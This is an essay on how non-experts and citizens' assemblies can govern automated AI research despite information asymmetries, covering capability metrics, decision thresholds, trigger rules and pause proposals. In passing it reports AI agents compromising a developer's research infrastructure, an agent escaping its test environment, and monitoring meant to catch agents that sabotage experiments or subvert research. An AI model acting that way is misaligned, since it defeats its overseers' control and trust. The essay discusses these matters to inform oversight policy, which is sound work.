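# What non-experts can usefully decide about automated AI research when developers hold the evidence

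## Automated AI research and what outsiders cannot see

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of developing AI, from choosing ideas to running and analysing experiments. It ranges from an engineer asking a chatbot for a few lines of code to an AI system designing and training its own successor without human help, a still hypothetical process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Practice in late 2026 is between these extremes. Leading developers, including the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, use their own models, often before public release, for much of the daily work of building the next ones.

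*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives two reasons why automated AI research matters outside the companies. As AI systems take over more of the research, people understand and control less of it, and if the research speeds up, everyone has less time to respond to its products. Many decisions about such risks fall to non-experts, meaning people without specialist training in AI development, such as citizens, legislators and judges. Nearly all of them, like most experts, are also outsiders, meaning they have no routine access to a developer's internal information. This is an information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not.

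### The stages of the work

An AI research project starts with an idea, for instance that a different mix of training text would make a model better at mathematics. Someone designs an experiment to test it, often on a small model because training a large one is expensive. Someone writes the code, starts the run and watches for crashes. Then someone judges from the results whether the gain is real and whether the change belongs in the company's next big training run. Toner and colleagues divide this work between research scientists, who mostly choose ideas, design experiments and interpret surprises, and research engineers, who mostly write code, run experiments and fix what breaks.

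AI has advanced unevenly across these stages. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) breaks down what the company's researchers ask of coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps with little supervision. Use grew in every category between January and August, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the agents' output. By mid-August the agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, though people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

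EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports later figures from the company, in which agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

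### Measuring how far it has gone

The best-known outside measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, counted in the time a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks METR averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

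P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the chance is one half.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold each year. METR's earlier trend of one doubling every seven months would have meant a little over threefold a year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

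The 27 hours in a 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check, so the horizon doesn't show that a model can do any job that takes a person 27 hours. The human times are also closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project. Even on METR's tasks, success varies among tasks of similar length. One GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

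METR also asked models to do work that depends more on judgement, designing new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research, so this failure is more directly relevant to whether that research can be fully automated than another success at coding would be.

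Several outsiders have checked some of METR's statistics. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold jumps.

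*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a more damaging comparison, between benchmark-based estimates and what OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected because real work is messier than METR's tasks, but a gap that large means nobody should read a time horizon as a description of work inside a company. The trend on checkable tasks is solid, but we can't reliably infer research speed from it.

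### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Direct evidence on speed has to come from the developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

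Lines of code measure quantity, and some of the new code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software error, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not speed up any research project by four years.

The larger reason is that coding is only one part of research. Under Amdahl's law, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose, for illustration, that writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster. The project then goes about 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding could only double its speed. Anthropic has already run into this limit, as its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it. OpenAI names computing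 power as another constraint, which may tighten as others ease.

Researchers' own impressions of how much AI increases their output are not conclusive. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

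Anthropic nevertheless expects compounding acceleration. It argues that big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude does well. Amdahl's law limits the speed-up far less if only a single-digit percentage of the work needs human direction. If people still do 5% of the work at their old speed, research can go at most twenty times as fast, compared with twice as fast if they do half. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much of research requires judgement that AI cannot supply, and on whether that share will shrink.

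Anthropic's evidence on whether models can choose good next steps in research is suggestive but limited. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers. The best model's suggestion beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked those moments because the human's choice left room for improvement. On 127 others, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

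In a separate trial, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, compared with about 23% for two human researchers in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

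### Three kinds of ignorance

AI companies know some of what outsiders do not. For example, METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sharing the information would close this kind of gap, at least in principle.

Outsiders can see other facts but cannot tell what they mean. OpenAI disclosed that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. Agents may have made researchers more productive, but the company's supply of computing power had also grown, and the count does not measure how many experiments were worth running. OpenAI describes such data as "relatively easy to measure" and hard to interpret. More disclosure of the same kind would not help much, but an independent analyst with time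 and context might be able to explain what the data mean.

Some of the relevant facts are unknown even to developers. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can give a model the judgement to choose which research problems matter. A legislator with full access to the company's files would still have to decide without knowing the answer.

The CSET workshop suggests that much of the dispute over automated AI research is of this last sort. Its participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, and they held several incompatible views of how automation would go. In one, AI takes over a growing share of the work, each improvement speeds up the next, and progress explodes. In another, automation proceeds in the same way, but each gain is harder to achieve than the last, and capabilities level off early. In a third, the tasks that AI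 cannot do hold back progress, as Amdahl's law implies. In a fourth, research moves fast but keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

Toner and colleagues concluded that new data may not settle the disagreement between these views, because each side can explain away evidence that seems to contradict it. When a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a basic limit, while those who expect fast progress blame poor software tools that will soon be fixed. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect fast progress take it as a sign that progress will continue. Those who expect slow progress reply that these tasks were the easy ones to specify and check, so automating them quickly only means that AI will reach the next obstacle sooner.

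Later events fit this finding fairly well. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate to forecast, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Eleven days later, Naam concluded from OpenAI's and Google's internal figures that such forecasts were far off. They used different data, so this is not a clean test, but a year of much richer evidence had not brought the two camps into agreement.

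Evidence is still useful. The workshop's participants wanted better indicators and thought that collecting evidence systematically could give a much clearer picture. They disagreed widely about how likely an explosive acceleration is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and justifies preparing now. That agreement may be more useful to a non-expert than any single forecast.

### The decisions in dispute

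At least five decisions are open, and companies are making most of them by default.

- How fast should the research go? Anthropic would like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, but warns that a slowdown could simply let the least cautious developers catch up. Limits can also leak. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Within a week the computing power allotted to one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and increases for other models made up about 85% of the drop.
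- Which uses should governments permit? Developers often put new models to work on their own research before release, so a rule that applies only from the day of release would miss this use.
- How much of the work must a person review? Anthropic already has Claude check every proposed change to its code. By the company's estimate, such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Compulsory human review would be slower, and that may be part of its appeal.
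- What must developers disclose? Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. OpenAI says that it and other companies should have to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement in public.
- Who may order a halt? In July 2026, after agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, the company paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI itself decided when to stop and what could resume.

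People inside the companies want better ways to make the first of these decisions. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The signatories say there is a real risk that AI capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

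The signatories ask for a way to slow or pause AI development, but do not say when anyone should use it. Their support is still informative, because many of them see internal evidence that outsiders lack and still write that the amount of acceleration is hard to predict. It may partly reflect self-interest, since a limit on everyone would hurt a company less than stopping alone. But the request does not depend on a forecast that outsiders would have to take on trust. It leaves most of the political questions open. Anthropic points out that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Internal data could help with the trigger, but it cannot determine who should have the authority to judge.

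## Sorting questions by the information they need

Some of these decisions depend on facts that only developers have, while others hardly do. A legislator doesn't need to see OpenAI's internal records to decide whether companies should pay for their own inspections, but does need them to tell whether OpenAI's monitoring works. Most real questions involve both kinds of decision. Before a panel of non-experts considers one, someone should check whether the missing evidence could change the answer.

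### When hidden facts matter

Weather forecasters have a simple test for this. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, consider someone who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L, such as a governor who could evacuate a city before a possible hurricane. If the hurricane has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average, and evacuating costs C whatever happens. The governor should evacuate if pL is greater than C, or equivalently if

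p > C/L

The ratio C/L is a decision threshold, the probability at which the preferred action changes.

For a pause in automated AI research, C would include delayed medicines and lost revenue, and L would be the harm that the pause prevents. With invented values of C = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 5%. If every credible estimate of p lies between 10% and 40%, a panel with these values should pause. A company's secret files might show whether the risk is nearer to 10% or 40%, but that wouldn't change the choice.

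This works only if the range covers what insiders might know. A panel that builds the range from outsiders' guesses alone could miss a possibility that would change its decision, so it should also ask people with access to the evidence for their estimates, even when they cannot give their reasons.

The calculation also assumes that a pause prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a fraction e, the threshold rises to C/(eL). With the same invented numbers, the threshold is 10% if a pause prevents half the loss and 20% if it prevents a quarter. The second threshold is well inside the range of estimates, so evidence about p now matters. Evidence about e matters too, and much of it is not in any one company's files because it concerns whether other developers would also stop. If a pause let careless developers take the lead, as Anthropic fears, e could be negative, and then no value of p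 would justify pausing.

When the threshold falls inside the range, one can calculate what access is worth. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that, for people who are neutral about risk, the value of information is the average gain from learning an uncertain fact before choosing. With C = 1 and L = 20 as before, suppose p is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. (These numbers are invented too.) The average is 6%, just above the threshold, so a panel that knows nothing more should pause and lose 1.0. If it could learn the true value, it would still pause at 10% and lose 1.0, but at 2% it would let the research continue, with an expected loss of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. The average loss would then be 0.7, so access is worth 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3. The panel shouldn't seek access if the expense, delay and risk of leaks would together outweigh that gain.

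Real evidence is rarely so conclusive. Suppose that an auditor's report points to the right value 80% of the time. A reassuring report would lower the panel's estimate to 3.6% and a worrying one would raise it to 8.4%, so the panel would act differently on each, and access would be worth 0.14. If the report is right only 60% of the time, a reassuring one lowers the estimate to 5.2%, which is still above the threshold. The panel would pause whatever the report said, so the report is worth nothing for this decision. A company can easily make a report useless for the decision in this way by removing most of the evidence before outsiders read it.

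Researchers have estimated the value of information for real questions about AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three exceptionally accurate generalist forecasters. They used the interviews to write 75 forecasting questions whose answers would shift the participants' views on AI risk, then estimated how informative each would be about human extinction. A panel could use the same approach to decide which secrets are worth asking for.

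All of this minimises average losses, which may not be what people want when the worst outcome is a catastrophe. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, modelled a series of 30 forecasts in which the event happens once on average and prevention costs a tenth of the loss. A false alarm rate of 8% gave the lowest average loss, but a rate of 23% was best for limiting very large losses. A panel that mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome may therefore reasonably act on a probability below C/L. The direction of this result is more useful than its size, because the model assumes independent, repeated events and people would not get 30 chances to prevent an AI catastrophe.

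A panel can decide how probable a catastrophe must be to justify a pause without assigning a value to the catastrophe. Doctors set treatment thresholds in a similar way. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because waiting can kill, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy. A panel could say how many needless pauses it would accept to avoid one missed catastrophe. If it would accept 19, its threshold is a 5% probability of catastrophe, since one pause in 20 would be necessary at that probability.

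### Sorting a question

Sorting a question starts with rewriting it as a choice between actions. A panel can decide whether a company should stop using a model for research if the model behaves in a certain way, for example, but not whether automated AI research is dangerous. A question that contains several choices is best split up. Each choice then goes through three steps.

1. Ask whether two people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about the answer. If they could not, leave the question to specialists with access.
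2. If they could, check whether the panel's preferred action stays the same across the whole range of credible estimates. If it does, decide now.
3. If the preferred action changes somewhere in that range, ask whether anyone can state and measure the point at which it changes. If so, adopt a trigger rule, a decision made in advance that a stated action follows if a stated condition is met. If not, decide the process, meaning who must gather the missing facts and who must see them.

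Some questions are about process from the start and can go straight into the process class. Here is how the sorting works for ten questions about automated AI research.

| Question | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What level of catastrophic risk is acceptable? | Decide now | People who agree on the size of a risk can disagree about whether to take it |
| Who should pay for inspections and bear the cost of a pause? | Decide now | This is mainly about fairness |
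| Should the government fund its own monitoring of AI research? | Decide now | The cost is small enough to justify at almost any credible risk |
| May companies use their newest models for AI research? | Decide now | The costs and benefits of a limit rise together |
| Should AI research pause? | Trigger rule | Credible estimates fall on both sides of most thresholds |
| Should work stop if the staff responsible cannot explain it? | Trigger rule | An examiner can test the condition |
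| What must companies report, and to whom? | Decide the process | The answer determines which facts anyone will have later |
| Who rules on whether a trigger condition holds? | Decide the process | This is about authority |
| Would a company's monitoring catch an AI agent that sabotaged experiments? | Leave to specialists | Testing it requires access to the real system |
| Why did an agent escape from its test environment? | Leave to specialists | The answer is in logs that few people can read |

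### Hard cases

Estimating a company's risk is a job for specialists, but nothing in the company's files can establish what level of risk is tolerable. For example, the forecasting group AI Futures Project suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that a government could require each company to keep its existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, below 1% a month. For comparison, it cites the US aviation regulator's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for a catastrophic failure.

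How low the risk could realistically go is the one fact that matters here. AI Futures Project derived its 1% from an invented example in which regulation cut the total chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while the US stayed ahead of China. A panel might accept 1% if the alternative were worse but reject it if 0.1% were achievable. It can still decide now by giving an answer for each case.

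Whether to fund government monitoring is an easier question because monitoring costs little compared with the harm at issue. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The threshold for justifying that spending is very low, which also helps explain why the CSET workshop's participants favoured preparing even though they disagreed about explosive progress.

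A pause would be far more disruptive, and the same disagreement matters when deciding on one. IFP proposes a rule under which the government would specify which automated research activities pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. IFP thinks this might let opposed camps compromise, because they disagree partly about whether research will ever go that fast. A sceptic who expects slow progress also expects the rule never to apply, so they would lose little by agreeing to it, as long as the measurements don't give false alarms.

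Some people would object that this is too patient. If L includes human extinction, they would say, C/L may be so small that any credible probability exceeds it, and we should pause now. No company document about the level of risk would settle this dispute. Opponents of a pause have to argue that it would not work, or that C is also very large, for example because people would die waiting for treatments that AI could have helped to find. A non-expert can weigh the second argument without access to the developers' evidence.

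The bigger practical problem with a pause rule is measurement. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which such figures would trigger limits, and a non-expert has no basis for choosing 30% over 60% as the threshold.

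Experts are not confident about this either. The 25 AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) tended to doubt that red lines would work and to prefer transparency. One of them, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, thought that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people are worried about. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that metrics for recursive self-improvement and a system of certified assessors don't exist yet and will take years to build. For now, a panel can adopt the principle of a pause rule but has to treat the measurement as a process question. It should say who must develop the measure, when to review the rule, and which side has to prove its case in the meantime.

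Bodkin and colleagues propose a condition that is easier to test. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without AI help, as in a thesis defence. They would need to understand its design and what the code does thoroughly, but would not have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they fixed the problem. A team that failed repeatedly would have its right to release anything suspended.

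Making human understanding of the work a condition of continuing is a good candidate for a trigger rule, because a panel doesn't need to estimate any probabilities to hold that someone should understand what a company is building. However, a company could coach its staff, and people can understand a piece of work and still be wrong about whether it is safe. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for frontier AI with this condition, so there is no record of how it works in practice.

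The limit on new models is the most debatable entry under "decide now". AI Futures Project suggests that companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research. Companies would give up little if new models add little to research, and if new models add a lot, the larger sacrifice would also gain more time. A panel therefore has less need to know how much the newest model speeds up research, which is why AI Futures Project thinks that sceptics of rapid self-improvement might accept the rule. The argument is weaker if foreign developers ignore the limit, because a larger speed-up would still mean a larger sacrifice but might not gain more time. Safety researchers would also lose the best tools unless the rule exempted them. A panel could reasonably approve the principle and leave the number of months and any exemptions to specialists.

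Reporting is also only partly a technical matter. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists several measures that companies could report to governments in confidence, including how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, how often it tries to subvert the research, and how a company divides its computing power. Specialists are better placed to judge which measures are informative. But how much oversight is enough is a question for the public. Chan and colleagues deliberately leave it open because oversight can slow research and cost money, and people weigh these things differently.

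### What to ask of a citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot to mirror a population. Its members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Xiyue (August 2026) reaches a similar division in the essay *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* by considering four tasks that an assembly might take on.

Xiyue considers assemblies exceptionally well suited to expressing values, including how much risk a society will accept and for what. Nobody needs these answers within hours, so an assembly's slowness is an advantage. Xiyue's example is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose members turned a long-term emissions target into concrete proposals while debating who should bear the burden.

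Diagnosing a technical incident is a poor fit for non-experts because it has to happen quickly and takes specialised knowledge, and sharing the details with a large group could be dangerous. Xiyue adds that citizens can understand the basics of an incident, but are not the right people to find its cause.

Choosing an emergency response is harder, because officials have to act fast but should stay within limits the public has accepted. Xiyue proposes that an assembly help set those limits beforehand. Afterwards, an assembly could review whether institutions acted legitimately, and so hold them to the values it stated at the start.

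The essay argues its case with one brief example and does not test whether assemblies do these things well. Most of it fits the sorting above, with articulating values under "decide now" and diagnosis left to specialists. Limits on emergency action define what officials may do, so they differ slightly from trigger rules, which define what officials must do. An assembly could write both, for example by allowing officials to suspend a company's AI agents for two weeks without a hearing, and requiring them to do so if agents have taken over research infrastructure, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

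Xiyue's proposal needs an addition for reviewing legitimacy, which depends on who knew what and when as well as on values. To judge whether OpenAI stopped its training soon enough in July, an assembly would need to know when staff first noticed the problem and what they did next. Unless someone had already required companies to keep and hand over records of this, the assembly would have to rely on the company's own account. None of Xiyue's four tasks includes setting that requirement, so it helps to treat process as a separate class of question.

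### Values inside technical judgements

Sorting questions this way assumes that people can separate questions of fact from questions of value. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that they cannot fully separate them when scientific mistakes have social consequences. Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Evidence never removes this risk entirely, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and Douglas thinks this should depend partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Scientists face this decision when they choose a method, classify ambiguous data and interpret results, usually long before a policymaker sees a conclusion.

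Douglas's main example is research on whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer. In one experiment, researchers gave it to groups of 50 female rats and found no significant rise in liver tumours at the lowest dose. That dose may have been harmless, or the groups may have been too small to reveal the harm. Fifty rats are too few to detect one extra cancer per hundred animals, a rate that would matter a great deal in a population of millions. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the US.

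Tests of AI safeguards have the same problem. Suppose a company's monitoring misses one sabotage attempt in every hundred. It would have a 61% chance (0.99 to the power of 50) of catching every attempt in 50 independent tests. Evaluators would need about 300 tests without a miss to rule out a 1% miss rate with 95% confidence. Whether to run 50 tests or 300 depends on how bad a delay would be and how much harm a missed attempt could do. The table leaves "does the safeguard work?" to specialists, but answering it involves this value judgement.

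The best reply is to separate out that judgement and make it visible. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, argues that risk assessors need not declare a hypothesis true or false. They can report probabilities, use several models where the right one is uncertain, and leave the weighing of consequences to an explicit decision analysis. An evaluator would then report no misses in 50 tests, which is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 6%, and the panel would decide whether 6% is acceptable. MacGillivray also relates the political objection that scientists have no special authority to weigh social harms and do not represent the public. This objection is a reason to give such choices to a panel.

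This works well for sample sizes and pass marks, but less well for choices that nobody foresaw, such as whether an odd action by an agent counts as attempted sabotage. Evaluators make too many such calls to attach a probability to each or consult the panel every time. MacGillivray points out that regulators often set default rules for these situations, which moves responsibility from the individual analyst to an institution. A panel could likewise tell evaluators which kind of mistake to try harder to avoid and ask them to record the decisions that were close.

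It could also choose evaluators with different values. Douglas (2017) argues in *Science, Values, and Citizens* that it is rational to trust experts who share one's values, because they will require as much evidence as one would oneself. In the dispute over whether a class of pesticides harms bees, for example, someone who worries most about bees should listen to scientists who worry about them too. If evaluators with opposite concerns agree about a safeguard, their values probably made little difference to the verdict.

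Questions can still be worth sorting even if values play a part in almost every scientific decision, because values matter more in some decisions than in others. *The scope and force of epistemic risk* (2016) recounts an exchange in which Joyce Havstad objected that an argument that applies to almost every scientific decision does not pick out the ones that need ethical debate. But Douglas accepts that values matter little when a mistake is very unlikely or would affect nothing outside the research, and the threshold test extends this. Specialists can decide whether a safeguard passes if the result would be the same under any reasonable standard of evidence, but the panel should set the number of clean tests required if 50 would satisfy one reasonable person and not another.

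### Who writes the question

Another objection is that whoever frames the question controls the answer. For example, if three companies each ran at the proposed 1% monthly cap for a year, the combined risk would be about 30%. A panel might well accept "1% a month" and reject "30% a year", although these describe the same policy.

Vague words cause similar trouble. AI Futures Project and IFP both wrote about "pacing" in response to the employees' statement of July 2026. AI Futures Project uses the word to mean controlling when AI above a certain capability level arrives, and its options start with a temporary pause. Pacing in IFP's sense might still allow much faster progress than today's. A panel that voted for "pacing" would have endorsed both without choosing between them.

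The framing also determines which evidence people collect. Douglas describes parents who want to know why a vaccine occasionally harms a particular child. Researchers have mostly studied whether vaccines are safe and effective in general, so the parents get accurate answers to a different question. Similarly, a company could give a panel plenty of productivity data when the panel members want to know who can stop a training run.

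Sorting questions also frames them, because calling a question technical takes the decision away from the public. A company that doesn't want limits therefore has a strong reason to call limits technical. MacGillivray, who defends value-free risk assessment, readily concedes that values affect which risks to study, which options to consider and how to choose between them.

No wording is neutral, so the remedy has to address who controls it. A panel should be able to rewrite its question, add options and move a question from one class to another, and the body that commissions the panel should have no stake in the result. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes among its options an expert group with money to commission public deliberation from existing bodies. The group could, for instance, ask a standing climate assembly to consider AI's environmental impact. This would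 move the power to frame questions from companies and ministers to the expert group, which would also need oversight.

Organisers can also easily check whether answers depend on wording by giving separate groups the same choice in different words. They can state the risk per month or per year, or describe the choice as banning further work or permitting it. If the groups give clearly different answers, none of them is firm enough to become a trigger rule.

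## What randomly selected citizens can judge

A citizens' assembly could take on many of the questions left to non-experts, such as how much risk is acceptable or what companies must report. Governments and other organisations have held more than 1,000 such panels worldwide, according to *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026). A few have dealt with AI, but mostly with how people should use it rather than how companies develop it.

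### How an assembly works

In November 2025 the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. The center's final report, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), describes the procedure step by step.

Switzerland's statistical office drew 7,000 addresses at random, and the organisers sent each one a questionnaire about AI. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing to attend for four days, and the organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers by lot. They adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection so that the group would match targets for age, sex, education and political leaning as closely as possible.

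The lottery stops organisers and pressure groups from picking the members, and the targets correct for some people being keener to volunteer than others. People with a university-level education made up 44% of those who answered, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the assembly. But there was only about one volunteer for every 40 addresses, and people willing to give up two weekends to discuss AI may differ from their neighbours in ways that organisers don't measure and so can't correct for.

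On the first day, members agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introduction to how AI works and questioned two members of parliament. On the second, they heard more experts, discussed their concerns in small groups and voted on which mattered most, which left eight clusters of issues. They cut these to five on the third day and set objectives for each. On the last day, small groups drafted proposals and the whole assembly debated them, voting where it had to choose. Staff edited the wording on a large screen while members watched, and the assembly finished with 20 proposals.

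Forty people can have a varied discussion, but they are too few to measure public opinion. If opinion is evenly split, a simple random sample of n people has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.25/n)

The margin of sampling error in a vote is about 15 percentage points for a panel of 40 randomly selected people and 4 points for a panel of 500. A panel of 40 also has a 13% chance (0.95 to the power of 40) of including nobody who holds a view shared by one person in 20. An assembly's proposals and reasons are therefore more informative than its vote counts.

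Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, are better suited to measuring how opinions change. Several hundred people discuss an issue in small groups and question experts, as in an assembly. Instead of trying to agree on recommendations, they fill in the same confidential questionnaire before and after.

### Three panels on AI

Snohomish County in Washington State held an assembly in spring 2026 on how the county government should use AI. Sanford (2026) writes in *The Newsfeed* that the idea came partly from news reports about local officials' use of ChatGPT. The county council backed the process with a resolution, and the nonprofit Civic Genius ran it. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, members met for about 40 hours over three weekends.

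National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* put the assembly at 40 members, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) puts it at 29. The voting suggests that 29 is right, at least for the final day. Recommendations needed 80% support to pass, and one against using AI to replace whole departments got 79%, which matches 23 votes out of 29 but no possible count out of 40. With 29 voters, one more vote would have passed it. The assembly approved 35 recommendations.

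The other panel was a deliberative poll on AI agents, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held online in November 2025 with 503 people from the US and India. The lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives the main questions as how people should use agents and where users find them most valuable.

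The table sorts the main results of the three panels. Values include spending priorities, since these express what people think is worth paying for.

| Panel | Values | Process rules | Technical prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking Switzerland | AI should serve people, who should be free not to use it; fund research, retraining and human contact | A federal AI office; an independent audit body; a right for authors to refuse AI use of their work | A tamper-proof digital label for work made by humans |
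| Snohomish County | Humans should always make the final decision | Tell residents when staff use AI to answer emails; set up an oversight board; test new systems in pilot projects | A maximum error rate, which one group proposed while drafting |
| US and India | Agents suit low-risk tasks; medical and financial ones need caution | Get the user's approval before an agent completes an action; tell people when they are dealing with an agent | Ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing from location or language |

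The process rules were generally the easiest to act on. Snohomish County could adopt the rule on emails at once, because it is clear who must do what and when. A software company could also build in a request for approval. The Swiss proposals were often vaguer. The proposed federal AI office is a definite step, although the assembly left its powers open. The proposal to tax companies whose AI causes lasting job losses includes no rate and no test of what caused a loss. The difference is probably largely due to the remit. Snohomish's members wrote rules for one government about tools it already used, while the Swiss members addressed politicians and society at large.

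The technical prescriptions were weaker. A digital signature can show who published a text and that nobody has changed it since, but it can't show that a human wrote it. Snohomish's error limit would have been a trigger rule, requiring the county to drop any system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time. Some members preferred 5%. Citizens are entitled to choose between the two, but someone first has to define an error, and a rate that is tolerable for drafting emails would be alarming for emergency calls. Members seem to have noticed the problem. Mehr Demokratie quotes one of their expert speakers, who recalled that they wanted to know whether a system could be wrong in a specific case and not just in the aggregate.

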